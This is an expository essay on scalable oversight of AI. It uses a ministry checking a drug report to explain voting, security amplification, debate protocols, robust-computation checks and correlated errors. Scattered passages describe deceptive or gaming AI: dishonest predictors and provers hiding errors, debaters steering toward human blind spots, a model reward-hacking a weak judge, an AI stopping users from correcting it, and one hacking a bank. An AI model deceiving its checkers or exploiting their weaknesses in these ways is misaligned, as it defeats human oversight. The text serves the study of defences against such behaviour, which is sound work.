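Suppose the wording of one question in the ministry's tree leads each worker to the wrong answer 70% of the time. A majority vote of three workers is then wrong 78% of the time. With 21 workers the failure rate is 97%, and with 51 it is 99.9%. Adding workers makes the majority more likely to be wrong, even though they err independently, because the question misleads each of them more than half the time.

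A few extra votes can still raise average accuracy, which makes the damage easy to miss. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) showed that when a test mixes easy and hard questions, accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows. For example, if workers are right 85% of the time on the easy three fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, one worker is right 67% of the time overall and a panel of five 71%. A panel of 101 is right only 61% of the time, because it gets nearly all the hard questions wrong, even though it gets nearly all the easy ones right.

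*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science problems and found that voting backfired on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for the other. Choosing the best number of votes for each problem would have raised accuracy by at most 14 to 17 points over a single answer. But nobody knows that number in advance, and neither agreement among the answers nor two other measures of the model's confidence predicted it.

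Stronger models can have the same trouble. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote over three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4 on questions about videos, while a single run scored 78.5. Gemini systematically misread some scenes, for example by counting the same thing twice when it appeared in two shots. When it got a question wrong, at least two of the three runs usually made the same misreading.

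Letting models reason for longer can make their mistakes more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared almost 75,000 answers from models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Matching answers are therefore weaker evidence of a right answer than they would be if the mistakes varied.

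### Making harmful questions harder to find

Reliability amplification, Christiano's approval vote among three workers, addresses random failures. In 2016 Christiano proposed security amplification as a companion, for inputs on which a worker fails consistently. Christiano calls such an input an attack, meaning any series of messages that makes a worker stop cooperating. It could be a clever argument for sabotage, a threat, or a phrase that happens to make a particular model fail.

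Even rare attacks can be dangerous. Suppose one in 100 million wordings of the malaria report would make every worker approve it. The ministry would almost never receive such a wording by accident, but a drug company that could try a million wordings a day on copies of the same workers would need only about 100 days to find one. Christiano therefore measures security by how hard it is to find an attack, and wants each round of the procedure to multiply that difficulty. If one round made attacks 1,000 times harder to find, the company would need about 270 years.

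The procedure also has to work when nobody knows what the attacks are. An opponent smarter than the designers may find weaknesses they would never think of, so the designers can't rely on listing the dangerous inputs and blocking them.

### Meta-execution

Christiano's candidate for security amplification was meta-execution, in which no worker sees the whole question. The system stores the question as a set of messages, which are short texts that can contain pointers to other messages. A worker sees the text of a message but only a label, such as [1], in place of anything it points to. The worker can then do four things:

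- open a pointer and read the message behind it;
- start a fresh worker;
- send a worker a message, which may contain pointers, and read the reply;
- finish by replying to whoever asked.

Each message opened or sent uses up part of a fixed budget, which a worker shares with the workers it consults.

Suppose the ministry asks whether the table on page 112 supports the report's claim about liver trouble.

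1. The first worker sees "Does [1] support [2]?" and opens neither pointer. It asks a second worker what kind of claim [2] is.
2. The second worker opens [2] and reads "[3] was as rare among [4] as among [5]". It replies that the claim compares how common [3] was in [4] and in [5].
3. The first worker asks a third what share of [4] had [3], according to [1]. The third worker delegates the lookups. One helper sees a cell containing 14, another sees a cell containing 700, and a third divides 14 by 700. The result comes back as [6].
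4. The same steps for [5] produce [7].
5. A last worker sees "Is 2% about the same as 2%?" and answers yes. The first worker replies that the table supports the claim.

No worker has read the whole table. If its caption contains an argument that would persuade any reader to approve the drug, no worker has read that argument either.

Christiano's example is a worker that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Meta-execution would split a sentence containing the phrase into words and give each word to a different worker, so putting the phrase in the report wouldn't be enough to cause the failure. An attacker would have to get the workers to write the phrase to one another. The workers can make this difficult by varying their wording at random, and voting can deal with the few cases where the phrase comes up by chance.

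Misleading arguments are harder to break down than phrases. Workers could check whether one step follows from two earlier ones without reading the whole argument, but Christiano conceded that some arguments might stay convincing however finely the workers divided them. Security amplification would never make the system safe from such an argument, though Christiano was unsure whether to call it misleading.

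In a note added later, Christiano wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own.

### The case for security amplification

Christiano also gave a more general argument for why splitting questions might make a group safer than its members. It starts with a measure of complexity. Imagine asking a well-meaning person to pick a question at random, and let µ(Q) be the probability that the person picks Q. The complexity of Q is then

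k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

so that common questions are simple and unusual ones are complex. Some questions are too simple to split any further. If the simplest attack is more complex than all of those, a group can split any dangerous question until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack. A group made of such groups would resist still more complex attacks, and so on. This works only if simple questions are safe, if complex questions can be split into simpler ones, and if a group of well-behaved workers behaves well.

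People can test whether simple questions are safe. Christiano estimated that ten people writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million in a year. If they deliberately looked for attacks, they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling, so they could cover the equivalent of 100 million random questions. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions contained no attack, but not a set of 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases, while 10³⁰ corresponds to phrases of seven or eight words. Safety is therefore already uncertain for very short questions, such as the six-word "Does the drug harm the liver?"

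Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has debated the proposal with Christiano at length, had already questioned this kind of testing. Christiano had said that it would be enough to withstand opponents no smarter than the best AI that available computing power could produce, and had suggested having teams of testers search for failures. Dai did not see how the limit made the problem easier. Testers can report only the failures they recognise, and even an opponent within the limit may cause failures they miss.

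Christiano's argument that splitting makes questions simpler relies on how µ generates questions. Half the time, the imagined person thinks of a larger question and picks one of its subquestions. If each larger question has 16 subquestions, any one subquestion comes up at least 1/32 as often as all the larger questions that lead to it combined. So it is simpler than the question it came from if more than 32 equally common questions could have led to it. "Is [6] about the same as [7]?" passes this test because it could come from thousands of questions. But a subquestion that repeats most of the original, including any attack in it, may not pass. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected to find a better one.

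### Well-behaved workers in a badly behaved group

Christiano did not claim that a group of cooperative workers must itself be cooperative. Suppose one worker answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions sound innocent, but the second worker treats a rough description of the user's values as complete, and may recommend stopping the user from correcting it. A large group could also pick up harmful ideas because those ideas are good at spreading. One reader described the approach as building a bureaucracy from well-behaved agents, and doubted all of it because they saw no reason why the bureaucracy would behave well.

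Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed this objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. He called the system a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but can carry on a written conversation in it by following rules. Yudkowsky argued that good people could similarly carry out the steps of a harmful program without knowing what it does.

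Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that requires advanced mathematics. A large group of people who each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra, might together run a system that uses the technique. But none of them could tell whether the system was using it for good or ill, so their good intentions would not affect how the system used it.

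Christiano replied that a system goes wrong when something in it optimises for the wrong goal. The plan is to start with weak workers that don't do this and combine them in ways that add ability without adding harmful optimisation. Christiano agreed that a group of well-behaved workers could still do harmful work. Christiano thought the real disagreement was whether people can divide hard thinking into small pieces, which experiments on simple tasks could help settle. Overseers would still find it difficult to recognise harmful optimisation in a system that no single worker sees as a whole.

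The two also disagreed about an expensive form of redundancy. To get AI workers that imitate people faithfully, Christiano had once suggested training a million varied predictors, in the hope that at least one would be honest. Wherever their predictions differed, the developers would check what a real person did. Yudkowsky considered a dishonest predictor that inserts each false message with a probability of only one in a million. A million checks would raise the odds against this predictor by a factor of only about 2.7. Reliably ruling it out would take about 14 million checks, each requiring a day of someone's time.

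Christiano thought that better mathematics could reduce this to a small, fixed number of checks per dishonest predictor, but he had still become pessimistic about large groups of predictors. Yudkowsky's calculation shows how much checking it can take to catch a worker that rarely lies just by comparing its answers with other people's.

### What a small fragment hides

Limiting what workers see to protect them from manipulation may also keep them from noticing a mistake. Suppose a footnote on page 112 states that the table leaves out women who quit the trial. An official reading the page might notice the footnote. In the example of meta-execution above, one worker sees 14, another sees 700, and nobody asks either about footnotes. The first worker could ask whether any note changes the meaning of the table, but it would have to think of that question without seeing the table.

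Christiano accepted that the system would lose some abilities. People learn to translate from whole sentences and can't fully explain how they do it, so workers who see only a few words at a time would translate badly and might have to rely on a French dictionary. Christiano hoped that a worker limited to the billion most common questions could still, with enough copies, reason about anything and learn missing skills from outside sources. It is not known whether this is possible. At the lower limit of 10⁸ inputs, someone could write down a person's response to each one and replace the person with a table. Any doubt that many copies of this table could check the malaria report therefore also applies to people limited to those inputs.

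Dai argued that the same problem affects helpfulness, because understanding what someone means, and knowing when to ask them, relies on knowledge that people can't put into words. Workers who see only fragments might miss the ambiguity in a request and take it too literally. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into a bank without knowing that the user would object.

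Christiano called this a failure of competence, because the AI would not be trying to avoid correction. He expected a capable system not to make such an obvious mistake. But the ministry can correct a mistake only if someone notices it. Small fragments were safe in the Hanoi puzzle, where each call saw the whole position, but nobody can be sure in advance which parts of a 300-page report matter.

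### People who make the same mistake

Replacing copies of a model with different people helps less if the people tend to make the same mistake. One such tendency is confirmation bias, which leads people to look for and favour evidence for what they already believe. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how this bias affects people who check an AI system's answers.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave the probability that each answer was right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the participants also received six research questions that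 GPT-4 suggested to help them check that answer.

GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly. The participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% of the time with them, so accepting every answer would have worked slightly better than 20 minutes of checking. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in the wrong answer after their research, and some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. The research still helped somewhat, because participants moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones. But experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions for those 12 problems were likely to point a non-expert in the right direction.

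In Recchia and colleagues' model, the probability participants gave to the right answer also varied more between questions than between participants, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on a log-odds scale. The experiment did not include a majority vote, but large differences between questions suggest that one might work poorly. If everyone on a panel defers to GPT-4, the panel is right 75% of the time, regardless of its size.

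In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions while chatting with an older model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people chatting with it were right 69% of the time. People who also read a short AI-written argument for each of the two answers were right 73% of the time, still less often than the model alone.

Earlier work by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had seemed more promising, because people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had taken fewer turns (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6). Harder questions could explain the longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. If they are right, this strategy offers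 no protection on the questions where an overseer is most needed.

These results come from non-experts, older models and simple forms of help. Experts or a full debate might do better. Still, the results show that a person who starts by believing the AI can spend time checking a wrong answer and end up more convinced of it.

### Asking the question another way

If one wording misleads every worker, the ministry can vary the question instead of the workers. Christiano similarly suggested trying random variants of the input for intuitions that workers can't break down any further, so that a flaw in one wording would affect only some of the answers.

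Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested how much wording affects models' answers. They reworded questions from four benchmarks, checked that the meaning had not changed, and gave them to 13 models with random sampling switched off. Models gave conflicting answers to up to 47% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy in per cent.

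| Questions | Original wording | Average over all wordings | Majority vote over all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short facts (SimpleQA) | 38.3 | 37.4 | 38.4 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.0 | 89.7 | 93.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 94.4 | 90.5 | 90.9 |

Voting over several wordings beat the average single wording on all four benchmarks, by 3.9 points in school mathematics and by 0.4 to 1.4 points elsewhere. But it rarely beat the original wording. Rewording corrected some wrong answers and made some right ones wrong. For the ministry, which can't know whether its own wording is unusually good or bad, the vote mostly protects against a bad one.

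Models often answered at least one reworded version of a question correctly when they got the original wrong, so a better way of choosing between the answers could get more questions right. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) describes a method that prefers answers that stay the same when the question is reworded. It beat ordinary majority voting by 0.8 to 2.4 points on five sets of questions.

A more ambitious approach is to reach the answer by a different method, such as having a model write and run a program. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested this on competition mathematics, separately counting rescues, where the new answer corrects a wrong majority, and regressions, where it replaces a right one. When the new answers came from programs, override rules with similar gains in accuracy differed in how many right answers they spoiled. For example, one rule could gain two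 answers through three rescues and one regression, and another through 20 rescues and 18 regressions. The ministry might reject the second rule because it introduces many more mistakes for the same gain. Bringing in another model could help a weak one, but the experiment did not show that this was better than using the stronger model alone.

None of this helps if every version of the question relies on the same faulty evidence, such as the incomplete table on page 112. A question about different evidence can expose the gap. If page 31 lists 760 women who started treatment and page 112 accounts for only 700, a worker who compares the two totals will find that 60 are missing, even without suspecting the table.

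The benefit of a second route depends on how often both routes mislead the workers at the same node. In the earlier example, 0.1% of nodes misled every worker, and the ministry's tree failed 67% of the time however many votes it used. Suppose the ministry answers every node by two routes, each of which misleads every worker at 0.1% of nodes, and an official correctly settles any disagreement. If the second route also misleads at a tenth of the nodes where the first does, and both then give the same wrong answer, the tree fails 10.5% of the time. If the two routes mislead independently, it fails about 0.1% of the time. In both cases the official settles only about two disagreements per tree, but the workers do roughly twice as much work.

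## Arguments that survive some wrong sub-answers

A second route to an answer protects one node against one misleading question. An argument can have similar protection built in if its conclusion rests on many different sub-answers and would stay the same even if some were wrong. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) show that such arguments also take much less work to check.

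In one example, an AI model doing a social science research project has to justify a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers in the field are correct and support it, so each paper becomes a subquestion. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the model says that 66 of them meet this test. If most of the papers actually fail it, at most 49 meet it, so at least 17 of the model's 66 favourable answers are false. A checker who reads one of the 66 papers at random then has about a 1 in 4 chance of catching a false answer. Reading ten raises the chance to 96%.

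If the model instead classifies only 50 of the 99 papers as supporting the assumption, one false answer among those 50 is enough to change the outcome, and the checker may have to read all 50 to find it. The table gives the figures for other majorities, assuming the checker judges every paper correctly.

| Papers the model counts as support | False answers needed to fake a majority | Chance that one check finds a false answer | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
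|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 48 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 21 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 10 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 5 |

### Measuring sensitivity

Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, to measure how easily wrong sub-answers can overturn a conclusion. In the example, 1/ρ is the chance that one random check finds a false answer, so ρ is 50 for the smallest possible majority and about 3.9 for a two-thirds majority.

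The general definition of sensitivity applies to any rule that turns sub-answers into a conclusion. A set of sub-answers is critical if changing all of them at once would change the conclusion. Each sub-answer gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights.

If the conclusion is false, the false sub-answers form a critical set, because correcting them would change the conclusion. A checker who picks a sub-answer with probability proportional to its weight therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one, even without knowing which ones are false. With 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a critical set, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17. As the number of papers grows, ρ approaches 4. If a conclusion needs all n sub-answers, each is a critical set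 by itself and must have weight 1, so ρ is n.

The ministry's tree is of this second kind, since each conclusion needs all ten of its sub-answers. Suppose the ministry could replace it with a tree in which each conclusion needs only six of its ten sub-answers, and the model says that all ten are favourable. If a conclusion is false, at least five of its sub-answers must be false, so ρ falls from 10 to 2. For the answer at the root to be wrong, at least five chapters must fail, with at least five failed claims in each and five false facts under each failed claim, for a total of at least 125 false facts.

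| | Every sub-answer needed | Six of ten needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at each node | 10 | 2 |
| False facts needed to overturn the root | 1 of 1,000 | 125 of 1,000 |
| Chance that one random check finds one | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | 950 | 23 |

But the ministry can't choose the rule freely. If the drug damages the liver, it is unsafe even if nine chapters on other subjects are good. A six-of-ten rule therefore suits ten separate studies of liver damage much better than ten different parts of a safety case.

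### Obfuscated arguments

In the original form of debate, the critic has to know which sub-answer is false. In the prime-counting example, the critic could find out by counting the primes in each half. But in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no fix for it and believed it might also limit amplification.

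Suppose a dishonest model defends the malaria drug with 1,000 statistical steps, one of which is wrong. The critic may know that the conclusion is false, perhaps from hospital records, but not which step is wrong. If the critic picks a step at random, the judge will almost always find that step correct and side with the dishonest model, even if that model doesn't know where the error is either.

The judge also can't reject every argument that the critic says has an error somewhere, because a critic could say the same of a sound argument with 1,000 steps.

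A debater could instead write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument can be far too long even for the AI to produce. Debate was supposed to avoid writing it all out by following a single path through the tree.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes the critic's task easier. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, only has to assign each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

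In the example with 1,000 steps, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99.9%. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is, so it can't show that any of these probabilities is too low. Yet together they are consistent with a false conclusion, since exactly one step may be wrong, with each equally likely to be the one. If neither model can find a flaw, the estimator now wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth, using not much more compute than the prover.

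The estimator can use the same method to defeat an honest argument that has 1,000 necessary steps. The honest prover can therefore be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Li and colleagues show that stability amounts to low sensitivity. With a two-thirds majority, the conclusion is false only if at least a quarter of the favourable answers are false, so small doubts about each paper can't defeat it.

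The protocol errs on the side of caution, because the estimator can still beat a false argument when it is unstable. But the ministry loses the ability to confirm some true claims, and might reject a sound report because the only known argument for it is unstable.

The main theorem in the first version was wrong. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given others). The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the separate probability of each subclaim. The three researchers who found and fixed the error joined the paper as authors and also wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* with Brown-Cohen.

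### A critic that doesn't need to find the lie

The newer protocol of Li and colleagues again uses a prover and a critic, but the critic only has to understand how the parts of the argument fit together.

1. The prover answers a question, splits it into subquestions and answers those as well. A rule fixed in advance, such as a majority, must lead from the sub-answers to the answer, or the prover loses.
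2. The critic calculates ρ for the sub-answers. If it is above an agreed limit, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks one sub-answer at random, using the weights from the definition of ρ. The prover then has to defend that sub-answer in the same way.
4. After d levels, a person answers the one question that remains. The prover wins if its answer is the same.

If the prover's answer at one level is false, the critic picks a false sub-answer with probability at least 1/ρ. One run with d levels therefore catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and about ρ^d runs give a good chance of catching it. Making a miss very unlikely multiplies the number of runs by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. The full tree has b^d questions at the bottom. With a fan-out b of 99, a sensitivity ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 970,299 questions, while the protocol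 needs 191 runs, each with one human answer, to catch a lie at least 95% of the time.

The guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, which holds only on average over many questions. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy may depend on how the prover lies. In the newer protocol, honest play is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other model does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much easier, though they have not trained any models this way.

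An honest prover still has to find an argument with low sensitivity and be able to answer every subquestion in it. If the only good argument is a sensitive one, the prover loses, as before.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better than ρ^d if it treats human judgement as a black box, which answers anyone's questions without revealing how it produces the answers. This black box, also called a human oracle, is a standard assumption in the theory of debate.

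The proof compares two imaginary worlds. The claim at the root is true in the first but false in the second, because people there answer a small set of questions differently. A checker that never asks a question from that set can't tell the worlds apart. For any checker that asks m questions, there is such a set from which it has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking a question. To be right 95% of the time in both worlds, a checker must therefore ask at least 0.9ρ^d questions, even if it can see the whole tree and has an honest critic's help.

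This limit applies to the total number of questions the critic and judge ask. An older protocol can let the judge ask only one question, but the debaters must then do work proportional to the full b^d.

Methods that inspect a computer program's internal workings can do better than methods that treat it as a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that this would work for people, because it would essentially require someone to "read the code" behind human judgement.

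### Checking a single model

Debate needs two models of equal ability, and one of them has to be honest. If the ministry has only copies of one model, and that model is biased toward approving the drug, the critic may be as corrupt as the prover. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, therefore describe ways to check a single untrusted model.

Their main condition is that the model's work is a robust computation, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human oracle's answers change. (ε is the share of wrong answers the computation can tolerate, not a worker's error rate.) They argue that human judgement is prone to error anyway, so a conclusion that changes with a few answers wouldn't mean much.

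In the paper's simplest protocol, the prover works through the entire computation and records every question and answer. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record so that it can't change an entry later. It then uses a standard technique to prove that the recorded answers lead to its conclusion, without the checker having to read the whole record. Finally, the checker picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the human oracle the same questions.

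False answers can't have changed the conclusion unless they make up more than a fraction ε of the record. If they do, checking randomly chosen answers against human answers misses all the false ones at most 13.5% of the time. With ε = 1%, this takes 200 human answers, whether the record has ten thousand entries or ten million. With 688 human answers, the chance of missing every false answer falls to 0.1%.

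No such shortcut works for every computation. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the checker has to verify each one. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that rules out a general method.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. In the ministry's original tree, even with seven votes at every node, four wrong votes at the same node are enough to overturn the conclusion. The tree can therefore tolerate only three wrong answers out of 7,777 if they may fall anywhere, and the checker would need more than 5,000 spot checks. Extra votes hardly help, because the tolerated share of wrong answers stays below 1 in 2,222 however many votes are added.

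Repeating questions works against scattered mistakes, but a robust argument must hold even when all the wrong answers fall in the worst possible place. So its conclusion must survive some wrong nodes, as it can under the six-of-ten rule. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into robustness in general.

They also have a protocol that needs only one question to the oracle and doesn't require robustness. It works if a low-degree polynomial (a simple algebraic formula) can reproduce the oracle's answers. A database can be converted into this form, but no one knows how to do this for human judgement.

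### Rewinding the model

The fingerprint in that protocol stops the prover from changing its answers once it learns which ones the checker will read. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, get the same protection by resetting the model. The checker controls the computer that runs the model, so it can restore the model from a saved snapshot before every question. The model then can't remember the other questions, so it can't adapt its answer to them. This fails if the model can leave itself notes somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind.

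The method applies to robust computations and uses no cryptography, so it doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. After a one-time preparation, the number of human answers the checker needs is proportional to 1/ε.

Guan and colleagues measured how much checking was needed, using a version of the handwritten-digit experiment from the original debate paper. They trained the same kind of six-pixel classifier, collected its verdicts on many random sets of pixels from the same image and took the majority. The number of verdicts ranged from 256 to about 67 million, but the median number the checker needed stayed between 74 and 80. The chance of accepting a false result was still below one in a trillion.

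This demonstrates efficiency on an unusually easy case. Guan and colleagues chose images on which the majority was correct and could survive changes to at least an eighth of the first 256 verdicts. They say that a checker could have estimated such a majority without any prover by sampling about as many verdicts. The protocol becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers, which never happened here. The reported runs also used honest provers, so the experiment did not test the protection against liars, which rests on the proof.

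On the largest tasks, the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct count. This figure excludes the time needed to restore a model from a snapshot. The protocol assumes that restoring takes no time, which would not be true for a large language model.

### Letting the critic overrule people

All of these protocols rely on people to answer the last few questions correctly. In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving, first author of the original debate paper, proposed a way to allow for human error. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

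Irving proposed letting the critic choose the errors before the debate. The critic can select any set of questions up to the fraction ε and replace the human answers to them with any others. If both models have unlimited computing power, the prover can win only if there is an argument that no such set of errors could overturn. Irving was less sure what would happen with realistic limits on the models.

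Suppose the critic may overrule ten of the ministry's thousand small checks. In the original tree, the critic could always defeat even a sound report by changing one answer. Under the six-of-ten rule, it would have to change 125 answers.

In practice, the critic would need a view on every question that might come up, which is too much to write down. Irving suggested saving a snapshot of the critic before the debate and asking it one question at a time, resetting it after each. The system could test it on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule people too often. But the critic would have to work out a great deal before the debate begins, and Irving acknowledged that this could be very hard.

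A bigger difficulty is choosing which questions to measure the fraction over. One option is the questions that people normally receive, but the debaters may learn to steer towards strange questions that people rarely see. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, most of the questions in a debate could come from that 1%. The other option is the questions that trained debaters actually put to people. Developers can observe those, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

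Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε by experiment, since the questions that matter often have no answer key. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Such comparisons give some idea of the error rate if developers also know which questions to sample, which is hard.

Irving also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks and then lowering it a little, an option Irving admitted "isn't amazing". This would show how much error the system can guard against while remaining useful, but the actual rate of human error could be higher.

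Dai also offered an analogy in which a perfect oracle that says whether any program will eventually stop replaces the people, and the debate is about one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. A critic that has already seen the topic could overrule the oracle's answers to all of the relevant questions, and the prover would then lose unless it could settle the matter without the oracle.

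The ministry would face the same problem if it measured the fraction over all the questions health officials receive. Questions about this malaria drug might make up far less than 1% of them, so the critic could overrule every answer about the drug and stay within its limit. Measuring over the questions in the debate would avoid this, but those questions change as the debaters learn.

### What experiments have tested

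The theorems about these protocols apply to simplified models of judgement. The models used by Li and colleagues and by Brown-Cohen and colleagues define whatever people answer at the bottom of the tree as true. The theorems do not show whether real arguments about drugs or AI systems have low sensitivity, and Chen and colleagues list the equivalent question about robustness as future work.

The closest experiments test parts of the idea. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 tried to persuade a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, to accept deliberately wrong answers to graduate-level science questions. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs when Sonnet argued for a plausible one, and in 18 of 198 when Sonnet was told to be more strategic. The difference could easily be chance. These rates apply to only two ways of lying, and a model trained against Haiku might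 persuade it more often. The test also did not require Sonnet's arguments to survive wrong sub-answers.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models through debate. A Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its answers. Without a critic, the Gemini model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The reward was an average of eight separate verdicts from the judge, but averaging verdicts from the same model did not remove its systematic errors.

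With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% in training with the true answers. The critic's comments had limits of up to 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer comments and won almost every time because the judge favoured length.

This result is encouraging for debate in general, but the critic in that experiment saw the whole solution and attacked it directly. The experiment had no tree of subquestions and no penalty for sensitive arguments.

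### Sub-answers that are wrong together

Basing a conclusion on the answers to different questions helps only if those answers don't all go wrong for the same reason. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a plan to have AI agents research whether the next generation of AI is safe. In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Together the papers look very convincing, but if they all rely on the same wrong theory of how AI agents behave, they may all be wrong.

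Suppose the ministry relies on ten studies, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and its conclusion fails only if at least five of them are wrong. If the errors are independent, this happens 0.16% of the time. Suppose instead that all ten studies share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, which would make them all wrong, and that independent errors bring each study's total chance of being wrong to 10%. The conclusion then fails 5% of the time, about 30 times as often, even though each study is as reliable as before.

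Bowkis and colleagues describe several ways in which such links arise. AI agents may share training data and weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Human reviewers share biases, as the people who checked GPT-4's answers did. The studies may use the same methods or concepts. Some links are easy to spot, but others are unknown, and several papers can be dependent as a group even when no two are correlated. The links can also change suddenly, for instance if a new model learns to influence its own training and so undermines every paper that assumed it couldn't.

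Random checks don't solve this problem, because they only catch a prover whose answer differs from the human one. If the person checking a study shares the prover's false assumption, their answers match and the study passes. In the ministry's case, ten analyses of liver damage might all use the incomplete table on page 112. An official could correctly confirm that all ten support the drug. The mistake would be in the rule that six favourable analyses are enough.

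Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight methods don't suit this kind of evidence. Debate usually treats a claim as a deduction from its subclaims, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. Some subquestions also remain hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Splitting the assessment can still help if each part is easier than the whole, but they call it an open question how often that is true.

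One response is to use less evidence. People could review only a few key papers, but they would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead produce a few new studies designed to capture what the whole collection showed. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies, and its success would measure how much the new studies had preserved. People could examine this smaller collection more carefully, although it could still inherit an assumption that all the original papers shared.

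A shared assumption can be added to the argument only if someone notices it, but adding it then raises the argument's sensitivity only a little. Suppose the ministry accepts the liver chapter only if at least six of ten analyses support it and the table on page 112 includes every woman who started treatment. The second condition is necessary, so it gets a weight of 1, and the sensitivity rises from 2 to 3. The critic would then check the table's completeness in a third of all runs that reach this chapter.
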